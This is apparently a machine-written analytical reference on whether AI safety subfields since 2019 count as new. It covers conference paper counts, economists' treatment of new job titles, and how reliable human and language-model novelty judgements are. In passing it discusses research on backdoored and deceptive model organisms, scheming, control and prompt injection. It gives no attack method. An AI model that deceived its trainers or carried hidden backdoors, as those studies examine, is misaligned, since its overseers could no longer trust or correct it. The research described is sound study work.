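A direct test would compare planted and natural versions of the same failure. Sycophancy would be a good choice because models develop it without anyone planting it, and AuditBench already includes models trained to defer to users. If the tools that work best on the planted version also work best on the natural one, researchers would have much more reason to trust model organisms.

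### Verdict profile

| Test | Result, December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Partly new | Networks with planted behaviour existed in 2017, but not models that could reason about deceiving their trainers |
| Mechanism | Mostly known for planted failures, undecided for natural ones | Training on bad examples is an old cause, and nobody has shown that a planted failure works like a natural one |
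| Method | Adapted | Planting and detection have precedents, but comparing training methods at equal behaviour strength goes further |
| Practitioner | New, but with gaps in its reading | Several institutions build on each other's models, while AuditBench does not cite BadNets or TrojAI |
| Stakes | Possibly different in kind | A failure that arises in honest training could affect every developer at once |

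The result of the object test depends on how narrowly the object is described. Both lines study networks with a fault that researchers put there, and that object is old. The narrower object, a network with the kind of deception that the 2023 proposal is concerned with, is new, because according to the proposal, models before GPT-4 and Claude mostly could not even explain such deception. The result of the mechanism test could also change if backdoor research turns out to be unable to explain why persistence increases with model size.

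The practitioner result rests on more than one company's work. Besides Anthropic, the studies here come from the AI Security Institute, Northeastern University and LASR Labs, a London training programme for safety researchers. The groups also share materials, since Wang and colleagues reanalysed the models that Szablewski and colleagues had released. Citation between the two lines of research is uneven, however. The TrojAI report discusses *Sleeper Agents*, and Dubiński and colleagues discuss backdoors, but AuditBench cites neither BadNets nor TrojAI.

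That omission may have affected the design of AuditBench. TrojAI mixed clean models with trojaned ones, so a detector that labeled every model trojaned would have scored badly. All 56 AuditBench models have something to find, so success rates on the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a clean model. A company deciding whether to release a model would need to know this false positive rate, and adding clean models to the benchmark would be an easy way to measure it.

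The stakes entry depends on a forecast about whether ordinary training will make all leading models deceptive. Users who learn that a supplier has planted a backdoor can switch suppliers, but they may have no alternative if every leading model is deceptive, which would be a different kind of harm. *Sleeper Agents* showed only that such deception would be hard to remove if it arose.

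## Counting the subfields created since 2019 under each test

The number of AI safety subfields that began after 2019 depends on the test you choose and how you treat partial results. For the four disputed cases, the count can be anything from zero to four on the same evidence.

### The four disputed cases

The table collects the verdict profiles. For interpretability, it uses the comparison with language research because most of the field now studies language models. The object entry for sycophancy combines "new" for capitulation with "undecided" for deference.

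| Test | Jailbreaks | Sycophancy | Interpretability | Model organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | New | Partly new | Old | Partly new |
| Mechanism | Partly new | Mostly known | Not applicable | Mostly known |
| Method | Adapted | Adapted | Adapted | Adapted |
| Practitioner | Partly new | Partly new | New | New |
| Stakes | Much larger | Much larger | Larger | Possibly different in kind |

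Eleven of the 19 applicable entries are neither clearly new nor clearly old. A strict count includes only entries marked "new" or "much larger". A lenient count also includes those marked "partly new", "adapted", "larger" or "possibly different in kind". Neither count includes entries marked "mostly known".

| Counting rule | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Object test alone | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
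| Mechanism test alone | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Method test alone | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Practitioner test alone | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Stakes test alone | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Any test | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| More than half of the tests that apply | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All of the tests that apply | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The "more than half" rule is the least stable of the three combined rules because it counts either none or all of the cases as new, depending only on how we treat partial results.

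Sycophancy passes the strict "any test" rule only because of its stakes. Stakes alone are not enough, so three of four is the better figure for that rule. Comparing interpretability with vision research instead would change its method entry to "new" and its object entry from "old" to "partly new". Interpretability would then pass every test that applies on the lenient count, as jailbreaks do.

### A longer list from conference papers

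These four cases are in the table because people argue about them, so they are a poor sample of AI safety as a whole. A 2026 project has a longer list. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR (2019 to 2026), ICML (2019 to 2026) and NeurIPS (2019 to 2025).

The model sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, which here meant advanced models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper.

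| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of all papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold. The conferences also accepted 4.4 times as many papers, so safety's share rose about 25-fold.

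The project's makers point out that much AI safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts rather than conference papers. They also call the border between safety and the neighbouring classes fuzzy. They have published their instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check them.

A bigger problem for judging newness is that the model was given only titles and abstracts. Two teams might run the same experiment on how easily a network is fooled, and the model might count only the paper whose abstract mentions the dangers of advanced AI. If researchers started presenting familiar work as AI safety, the total would rise without any new kind of research. Some of the growth since 2019 could be this relabelling, and the yearly totals can't show how much.

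### What the 17 subdomains include and miss

Six subdomains account for 89 per cent of the safety papers: interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards and scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check). Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, research on scheming and deception, and monitoring all began with almost no papers.

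These conferences had only nine safety papers in 2019, and each belongs to one subdomain, so at least eight of the 17 subdomains had no papers that year. Dating subfields by their first appearance there would therefore give at least eight new ones, but some of those could be much older areas whose papers appeared elsewhere.

The list also has no category for sycophancy, so papers about it must be scattered among the others. Model organisms have a category but only five papers, possibly because each paper can have only one label and a study that trains a deceptive model could be labelled as scheming. Carley and colleagues' default minimum of seven papers would exclude model organisms, although the area passes the practitioner test.

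### Which areas pass a growth threshold

Wang's criteria look for fast growth from a small start, using three-year averages. The conferences accepted an average of 60 safety papers a year in the three years ending in 2023, and 405 in the three years ending in 2025. The growth ratio is

405 / 60 = 6.75

AI safety therefore counts as emerging if the threshold is 5 but not if it is 10. Similarly, its starting size of 60 papers a year is small enough if the limit is 100 but too large if it is 50.

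Moving both periods back a year gives averages of 35 and 173 and a ratio of 4.9, which narrowly fails the lower threshold. Keeping the original periods but correcting for the growth of the conferences lowers the ratio more, to 4, because safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.1 to 4.4 per cent.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field built from 323 dated events, makes a second check possible because it includes yearly counts of preprints that match chosen keywords. One series covers safety as a whole and counts each preprint once, while the others cover single areas.

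| Papers counted | Yearly average, 2021–2023 | Yearly average, 2023–2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at the three conferences | 60 | 405 | 6.8 |
| Safety preprints | 556 | 2,298 | 4.1 |
| Preprints on mechanistic interpretability | 92 | 346 | 3.8 |
| Preprints on RLHF and related training | 114 | 1,021 | 8.9 |

At a threshold of 5, RLHF counts as emerging but mechanistic interpretability does not, which is nearly the reverse of what happened. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces RLHF to papers from 2016 and 2017, and attributes its recent growth to its adoption as a standard way to train commercial models. The community around mechanistic interpretability formed after 2019. The keyword counts are rough, and according to the same history, the shape of each curve is more reliable than the numbers. Even so, a growth threshold seems a bad way to find subfields that began after a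 given date.

### What researchers were already studying in 2019

A better way is to look at what existed before the cutoff. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three publication databases for papers from 1985 to 2019. They collected the data in January 2020, so their results describe the field almost exactly at the cutoff. They adjusted their searches until about 90 per cent of the sampled results were relevant.

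They found research in all eleven areas they searched:

- Interpretability contributed the most growth.
- AI ethics and adversarial robustness were also growing strongly, as were two smaller areas, value alignment and safe exploration (learning by trial and error without causing serious harm).
- Fairness and privacy grew slightly.
- AI policy had hardly any papers until 2018 and then grew quickly.
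- Distributional shift, reward hacking and interruptibility were small but seemed to be emerging. Distributional shift means that a system meets situations unlike its training data, and interruptibility means that people can stop it safely.

Four of these areas match subdomains in the conference list fairly directly: interpretability, adversarial robustness, value alignment (as alignment training) and policy. Juric and colleagues also discuss early work on scalable oversight, which split hard tasks into parts that people could judge. They mention a 2019 theory about trained systems that develop goals of their own, a precursor to today's research on scheming, but add that nobody had yet shown its relevance to real systems.

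Even a direct match can be jingle, where the same name refers to different things. The most common keywords in the collected papers included decision trees (1,017 papers) and fuzzy systems (929), neither of which has much to do with tracing circuits in a language model. Much of the work called interpretability in 2019 probably tried to explain simpler models to their users.

Juric and colleagues also observed that many interesting ideas appeared only on preprint servers or in blogs and their comments, which made people more likely to reinvent them. A search for precedents limited to journals and conferences will therefore miss some of the most relevant ones.

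### Who writes the papers

The conference project also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, training schemes and funders. It then used a language model to classify each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention.

About 600 papers had a confirmed link to a dedicated safety organisation. The share fell from five of the nine safety papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 available for checking in 2026, or 16 per cent. The project estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, which is too few to explain the fall. Most of the growth in safety papers has come from people outside these organisations.

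This complicates the practitioner test. The community has grown if the newcomers cite the dedicated groups and take up their problems, but not if they are machine-learning researchers who do much the same work as before and now mention safety in their abstracts. Both have probably happened, and we would need to compare the newcomers' reference lists with those of their earlier papers to find out how common each is.

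The ranking of organisations depends on the counting rule too. If each paper is credited to the organisation that probably led it, the top three are the training scheme MATS (48 papers), the Canadian institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). If any author's affiliation counts, the leading companies are Google DeepMind (107), OpenAI (74) and Anthropic (51). The first ranking favours MATS and Mila because the project credited non-commercial organisations more generously. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy received 120 acknowledgements and the next funder received 10, which means that much of the dedicated community has depended on a single donor.

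### Applying three tests to the 17 subdomains

The table applies the object, method and practitioner tests to every subdomain, with the end of 2019 as the cutoff. The verdicts are this reference's own, not the project's. They are rougher than the verdicts on the four disputed cases because each covers a whole area. The table omits the mechanism test because many subdomains are remedies for failures or ways of studying them. It omits the stakes test because stakes alone don't make a subfield new.

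| Subdomain | Papers | Object | Method | Practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Old | Adapted | New |
| Alignment training | 457 | Old | Adapted | Old |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Old | Old | Old |
| Red-teaming | 286 | New | Adapted | Partly new |
| Safeguards | 199 | New | Adapted | Partly new |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Partly new | Adapted | Partly new |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | New | Adapted | New |
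| Monitoring | 53 | New | Adapted | Partly new |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Partly new | Adapted | Old |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | New | Adapted | Partly new |
| Agent foundations | 27 | Old | Old | Old |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Old | Old | Old |
| Control | 9 | Partly new | Adapted | New |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | Old | Old | Old |
| Model organisms | 5 | Partly new | Adapted | New |
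| Biorisk | 3 | New | Adapted | Partly new |
| AI welfare | 2 | Partly new | Adapted | Partly new |

Red-teaming and safeguards get the same verdict as jailbreaks, since both now mostly concern general-purpose models trained to refuse some requests. Dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk work require models that can give dangerous help, and monitoring requires models that write out their reasoning or act for a user. Scheming counts as a new object even though the theory dates from 2019, because nobody could then observe a model reasoning about how to deceive its trainers.

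Control means limiting the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned. Its object is only partly new because Juric and colleagues had already recommended containing AI systems on isolated virtual machines. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, is easy to classify as old because *A genealogy of AI safety* dates it to 2013 at the latest.

That history also supports most of the practitioner column, since it dates the start of mechanistic interpretability, control, evaluations and model organisms to after 2019. Its dates depend on which events the compiler chose to record, so other areas may have started earlier or later than they appear to.

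| Counting rule | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Object test alone | 6 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Method test alone | 0 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Practitioner test alone | 4 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Any of the three | 9 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| At least two of the three | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| All three | 0 of 17 | 10 of 17 |

Only one subfield, dangerous-capability evaluations, strictly passes two tests. A new kind of system and a new group of specialists appeared there within a few years of each other.

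The four subdomains with a new community contain 31 per cent of the safety papers, more than the six with a new object, which contain 27 per cent. The only papers in both groups are the 55 on dangerous capabilities.

Both counts depend on how finely the field is divided. Research on jailbreaks alone is probably spread over three subdomains: adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards. A reader who commented on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which describes another database of safety papers, wanted to split adversarial robustness into several kinds of jailbreak, according to how the attacker works. That might help someone searching the database, but it would add several "new subfields" to a count without any new research.

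### Where to draw the edge of AI safety

The number of papers depends even more on what counts as AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research worldwide, lists 11,829 AI safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024. It puts these at 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. Its figures for China, 6,772 articles and 12 per cent, imply almost the same total. The conference project found 585 safety papers in those six years, about one for every 96 in the observatory's data.

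| Source | What it includes | Years | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 conference project | Papers at three conferences that a language model judged to be about safety | 2019–2026 | 2,328 |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Mostly papers that cite at least three of about 350 starting papers, if a language model agreed that they concern safety | Since 2020 | Nearly 4,000 |
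| *A genealogy of AI safety* | Preprints that use phrases specific to safety | 2021–2025 | 7,672 |
| ETO | Articles with English titles and abstracts that fit a very broad definition | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 |

For *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO tried to capture articles on everything commonly linked to safety, security and related concerns. It trained a model to identify these articles, and warns that the model sometimes includes irrelevant ones.

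The observatory's totals have also changed. An earlier update counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, 30 per cent of them (about 13,500) with American authors. The later figure is lower, at 11,829, even though the later period should contain more research. The observatory probably changed its data or model between the two updates.

A broad definition makes AI safety look older and slower to grow. Between 2019 and 2024, the observatory's count of articles with American authors rose 66 per cent, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose 41-fold. People will prefer the conference figures if they want AI safety to look like a sudden creation of recent AI progress, and the observatory's if they want it to look like a steady extension of older work.

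The share of subfields that are new also depends on which older areas the list includes. Seven of the areas that Juric and colleagues searched have no counterpart among the 17 subdomains: ethics, fairness, privacy, reward hacking, interruptibility, safe exploration and distributional shift. All seven existed by 2019. Adding them leaves the number of subfields with a new object at six but lowers their share from 35 per cent (six of 17) to 25 per cent (six of 24).

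### How economists separate new jobs from renamed ones

Economists who study new kinds of work face the same problem with job titles. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of about 35,000 job titles, which its staff use to sort people's descriptions of their jobs. When staff repeatedly see a title that doesn't match anything in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add.

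*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of this index from 1930 to 2018. The researchers used software to match similar titles, then removed rewordings by hand. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already listed. They kept a title if it added a specialised task, a method or tool, or a professional or educational requirement.

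These criteria resemble the object, method and practitioner tests, and a job title had to meet only one of them, so the economists were in effect using an "any test" rule. They estimate that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The comparable figure for AI safety is the "any test" count, which is 9 of 17 subdomains on the strict reading. Only one subdomain passes two tests on that reading, and using that count instead would make the field look misleadingly short of new work.

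The economists' rule readily counts specialisation as new work. An earlier draft of *New Frontiers* gives the example of car mechanics, whose job titles rose from 84 in 1940 to 134 in 2018, including an increase from four to nine in brake repair. Some of the added titles reflect new technology, such as hybrid cars, while others divide existing work more finely, much as the reader's proposal would divide jailbreaks.

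The Census Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues had to assume that if a third of an occupation's titles are new, a third of its jobs are too. The conference project has better data here because it counts the papers in each subdomain.

The choice of baseline also matters. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares two estimates of the share of employment in recently added job titles. The data behind *New Frontiers* put the share at 3.8 per cent in 1990 and 11.4 per cent in 2000, while an earlier study by Lin puts it at 8.2 per cent in 1990 and 4.4 per cent in 2000. The creation of new work therefore sped up in the 1990s by the first estimate and slowed down by the second.

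Official lists are slow to include new work. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000, although people had done the job for years. *Noise is Signal* (2026) reports a June 2026 search for "prompt engineer" in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The search returned 20 results, including aerospace and civil engineers, but none described the job.

Esposito and Zhang show that statistics can overstate job losses for years when they record losses at once but new work late. A list of subfields can lag in a similar way. Control has nine papers at the three conferences and model organisms have five, so a count based on conference papers in 2026 may be missing areas that will look well established by 2030.

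### What the counts imply about AI progress and research work

AI progress has almost certainly led to more safety research, whichever rule we use. Relabelling alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 9 to 999 papers, and the preprint counts also rise steeply. Whether AI progress has also led to new kinds of research depends on the counting rule.

The object test is the most relevant to the claim that AI progress creates new research work. Six subdomains strictly pass it, and in each, researchers study something that earlier systems could not do. An advance doesn't necessarily produce a subfield, since people still have to decide that the new ability is worth studying.

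The four areas that pass the practitioner test are weaker evidence, because money or fashion can also create a community. For evaluations, at least, grants don't seem to have come first. *A genealogy of AI safety* dates the first specialised group to 2022. It records about $97 million in grants specifically for evaluations, with none before 2024 and nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. It leaves out what companies spend on their own staff, so money may have played a larger part than the grant records show.

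No subdomain has wholly new methods, but 13 use adapted versions of existing ones. This suggests that existing expertise is still useful despite AI progress. A statistician or security researcher who moves into AI safety will need to learn how the methods have changed, but won't have to start from nothing.

Requiring a subfield to pass "at least two" or "all three" tests is too strict for this purpose, though a sceptic could use those rules to conclude that AI progress has created one new subfield, or none. A solar panel electrician works in an old trade and installs a new product, and most people would accept that solar power created the job. Requiring new methods and a separate profession as well would exclude most of the jobs that economists call new.

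To show that progress is the cause, we would have to compare areas it affected to different degrees. Autor and colleagues did this for jobs by matching patents to occupations. Inventions that improved or extended what an occupation produces led to new titles, while inventions that took over its tasks did not. New titles also appeared more often where demand rose for other reasons, such as a change in the age of the population. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI safety, for instance by checking whether subfields form sooner around abilities that improve quickly.

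A new subfield also doesn't necessarily create more work for people. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation may create new tasks for machines, which job titles can't show. Lists of subfields can't show these tasks either. For example, when interpretability researchers returned to studying single neurons, they depended on AI agents to describe more neurons than any human team could have handled.

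## Checking a verdict before relying on it

Entries such as "adapted" and "partly new" require judgement, so two careful people can fill in different verdict profiles for the same subfield. Anyone about to spend money or years of work based on a profile should first make the four checks below, in order.

### Have a second person apply the tests

The second assessor should get the worksheet but not the first assessor's verdict or reasons. If both work from the same worksheet, they can't disagree merely because they understood the subfield's name differently.

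Hiding the first verdict is important because people seldom give up a judgement they have already made. Evidence for this comes from the NeurIPS conference, which in 2021 had two committees review the same randomly chosen papers without knowing about each other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35 per cent. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

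The organisers later showed some of the senior reviewers what the other committee had written. These reviewers called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of responses, stood by their own committee in 45 per cent, and thought the other committee was right in only 7 per cent.

That experiment measured decisions to accept or reject, which depend on much more than novelty. But some of the disagreements arose because only one committee had found closely related earlier work, and studies of novelty alone also find a lot of disagreement:

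- Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, compared reviews of 182 conference submissions. Pairs of reviewers reached the same conclusion about novelty 62.8 per cent of the time.
- Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, looked for papers whose novelty scores all lay within one point of each other. Only 3,535 of 6,410 qualified, although some of the rest failed because they scored differently on two kinds of novelty.
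- *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) analyses expert scores for 98 research ideas on a ten-point scale. Two experts gave the same score 19.6 per cent of the time and came within one point 49.1 per cent of the time.

A second opinion is still worth having. If two assessors each give the right yes-or-no verdict three times in four, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), which is close to the rate Afzal and colleagues found. When they agree, they will be right 90 per cent of the time (0.5625 / 0.625).

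Afzal and colleagues traced the disagreements to three main causes: reviewers looked at different aspects of a paper, judged it at different levels of detail, or differed in how well they knew the field's history. Separate tests and an agreed level of detail should help with the first two, though nobody has measured by how much, but they don't fix gaps in knowledge. If both assessors have missed the same papers, their mistakes aren't independent, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

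### Ask a researcher from the older field for the closest precedent

The best way to fill such a gap is to show the worksheet's one-sentence description to someone who works in the comparison literature and ask what the closest earlier result is, what it would have predicted here, and what it leaves unexplained. These questions are better than "Is this new?", which invites an opinion.

The way experts are asked to assess novelty can change their verdict a lot. Si and colleagues had experts rate research proposals, and the experts found those written by a language model more novel than those written by people. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, then gave 13 experts 50 documents written by language models, including four proposals from the earlier study, and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts judged that 18 documents (36 per cent)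 either copied an existing method directly or largely mixed two or three existing methods. Researchers whose work had been matched confirmed 12 of these cases (24 per cent of all the documents).

The "resonance graph" in one of the four proposals was called a weighted adjacency matrix in the original paper. The reviewers in the first study had not noticed the match.

Telling people to find a precedent can also make them see one that isn't there. In four of Gupta and Pruthi's cases, researchers who had written the supposed source lowered the similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale. An assessor should check a claimed precedent with someone who knows that work well. Gupta and Pruthi had no human-written proposals for comparison, so we don't know how often the same search would have found precedents for those.

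### Can a language model be the second judge?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models are useful for collecting evidence for both checks but poor at giving the verdict.

Schopf and Färber gave seven models research ideas together with related papers, and asked them to rate each idea on a five-level scale from "not novel" to "highly novel". The best model, GPT-5, scored 17.2 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the five levels and runs from 0 to 100. Choosing levels at random would score about 18.5 on the same 277 test ideas. GPT-5's ratings were off by 0.93 levels on average, compared with 0.86 for answering "somewhat novel" every time. Catching relabelling requires identifying ideas that are not novel, and no model correctly identified any of these.

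Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) repeated the test in *Think-Probe-Respond* with models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the best score was 17.1. The models again favoured the middle of the scale, although their written reasons covered most of the human reviewers' points. The researchers got better verdicts by training simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, but even the best classifier scored only 25.2.

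*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that disagreement among human reviewers limits how well any model can match them. That only partly explains the models' shortfall here, because Schopf and Färber kept only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed.

Models also seem to favour questions written by other models. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions from GPT-5.5 with questions pursued in published papers. In 50 blinded comparisons, one expert found the published question less obvious 78 per cent of the time, and the other 56 per cent. Two language models chose GPT-5.5's question 82 and 52 per cent of the time. The experts agreed with each other in only 60 per cent of cases, which makes them an unreliable standard, but they agreed with the models even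 less often (22 to 40 per cent).

Newer models may still have some of this weakness. *rTaste* (2026) tested research agents built on models including GPT-6 Astra and found that the agents were worse at judging their own proposed experiments than at proposing them.

Detailed instructions improve a model's verdicts. Afzal and colleagues built a system that finds related papers, compares them with each claimed contribution and then writes an assessment. Its conclusions matched those of human reviewers 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 24.7 per cent for a plain request. GPT-4.1 both wrote the assessments and scored the agreement, so the true figure may be lower.

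Finding the precedent is harder for models than recognising it. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. Two models recognised the copy about 89 per cent of the time when given the original paper, but succeeded 51 and 69 per cent of the time when they had to search for it themselves. These were 2024 models, but different wording can mislead later systems too. The method in *Navigating Ideation Space* gave a proposal for "probabilistic opinion pooling" 9.79 out of 10 for novelty because it did not connect the proposal with the classical technique of linear opinion pooling. Experts gave the proposal 5.67.

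It is sensible to have a model list possible precedents and explain how each overlaps with the subfield, but to ignore its grade for novelty. Someone from the older field can then correct the list much faster than they could write it.

### Change the cutoff date and the level of detail

The third check is to repeat the tests with the cutoff date moved two or three years each way, and with the problem described one level more broadly and one level more narrowly. This shows how much the verdict depends on choices in the worksheet. The table includes part of this check for prompt injection, using the date when someone first observed the problem.

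| Description of the problem | Cutoff: end of 2017 | End of 2019 | End of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside input changes a command that a program builds | Old | Old | Old |
| Outside text changes what a language model treats as its instructions | New | New | Old |

The verdict "new" still holds with an earlier cutoff but not with a broader description. Justifying it therefore requires explaining why the narrower description is right, for instance because the two problems need different defences. More evidence about dates wouldn't help. With the 2022 cutoff, only the research community is still new.

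A verdict that would change under a different but defensible choice can still be useful, but it should include its conditions, such as "new since 2019 at this level of detail". A verdict based on publication counts should also include the threshold used, because a small change in the threshold can decide whether a topic counts as emerging.

### Write down what would reverse the verdict

A reader can check a verdict by writing down, for each entry that matters to the decision, one finding that would change it and where someone could look for that finding. The GPT-2 check for sycophancy is one example. For emergent misalignment, the mechanism entry would change to "known" if someone found a pre-2020 paper predicting that narrow harmful training would cause broad misbehaviour. "More research could change this" is too vague to use, because nobody can tell when it has happened.

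It is best to check the verdict before making the decision, because people who have already committed money find it easier to explain away an awkward result. The note should also have a review date.

### Incentives to call work new or old

Funding and attention mostly reward claims of newness. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes Rayner's "novelty trap", in which plentiful money and short deadlines encourage researchers to exaggerate how inventive their work is. A quantum physicist interviewed for *Hype in Science Communication* (2023) said the funding system "kind of forces you into twisting a little bit your story". *From Papers to Progress* (2026) finds a similar pressure in software engineering, where reviewers favour new techniques over replications and syntheses.

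Promotional vocabulary is the easiest sign to look for, but it is weak evidence. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) uses a list of 139 such words from American medical grant applications, including "first", "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented". *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) measured the frequency of these words in the introductions of 15,328 published papers and found almost no correlation (0.023) with a measure of novelty based on unusual combinations of references, though that measure is itself unreliable. Among moderately novel papers, reviewers disagreed more when the introduction was more promotional, so strong wording in a borderline case is a good reason for a second opinion.

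How a text treats earlier work is a better sign of bias. A biased author may cite little from before the cutoff date, coin a term without explaining what the older term leaves out, or compare the subfield only with a distant literature that nobody would expect to cover it. *Industry-academia research collaboration and knowledge co-creation* (2022) calls this "repackaging ideas" and recommends first stating the core problem in mathematical terms that don't depend on the current trend.

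The person best placed to name a precedent may also have a reason to exaggerate how close it is. *Optimists at Heart* (2022) recounts the economist Partha Dasgupta's view that academic research relies on giving prestige to whoever discovers something first. Earlier researchers keep that prestige if a problem counts as old, but it goes to the people who named the problem if it counts as new.

This bias tends to appear as a very broad description of the older work, or as an argument based on a shared word. A writer may call a problem "just" a case of something familiar without checking whether the familiar remedy works, or may cite mainly their own papers as precedents.

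A claim can be true even when the person making it has a motive to make it, as the well-documented accusations of reinvention in interpretability show. An assessor should use signs of bias to decide what to check, and base the verdict on the test results.

### Match the test to the decision

Few decisions depend on the whole profile, so the checks should concentrate on the entry that matters most.

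| Decision | Test to rely on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Will the old remedies work? | Mechanism | The standard defence against SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection |
| Whom should we hire, and what should we teach them? | Method | Uplift trials use adapted methods, so an expert in medical trials needs some extra training but not a new degree |
| Does the area need its own venue or community grants? | Practitioner | Model organism researchers form a group with gaps in its reading, so a joint workshop with backdoor researchers may help more than a separate one |
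| How much should we spend? | Stakes | AI-assisted cyberattacks are a much larger problem of the same kind, which justifies spending more on known defences |

Relying on a verdict of "new" from the wrong test can waste money. For example, a funder that assumes old remedies will fail because a subfield's community is new may pay for a search for remedies that already exist.

### A funding decision in which two tests disagree

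Suppose a foundation receives a request for $2 million to study AI purchasing agents that keep prices high without being told to. The applicants want $1.5 million to invent defences and $500,000 for fellowships and a yearly workshop. The first assessor's practitioner test gives "new", because about 80 researchers have begun to cite one another and meet regularly. The mechanism test gives "known", because each agent has learned that a price cut provokes a matching cut, which is how economists have long explained price-fixing between companies.

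A second assessor, who hasn't seen this profile, agrees with the verdict on the community but marks the mechanism "partly new" because the agents adjust prices every few seconds. The foundation asks a competition economist for the closest precedent. The economist describes sellers who used automatic pricing rules, and says that limiting how often they could change prices restored competition. The mechanism stays "known" when the foundation moves the cutoff date by three years, but becomes "new" when the foundation restricts the description to agents built on language models.

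The foundation decides each request by the test it depends on, because averaging the two results would suggest paying half of each request, which makes little sense. The $500,000 request depends on the practitioner test, so the foundation grants it on condition that economists help supervise the fellows. The $1.5 million request depends on the mechanism test. The foundation spends $200,000 of it on trying the old remedy on the new agents and holds back the other $1.3 million.

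It also writes down in advance what would reverse the verdict. If limiting price changes works on simple pricing programs but fails on the AI agents under the same conditions, the mechanism entry will change to "new" and the applicants can have the rest of the money to look for another defence.
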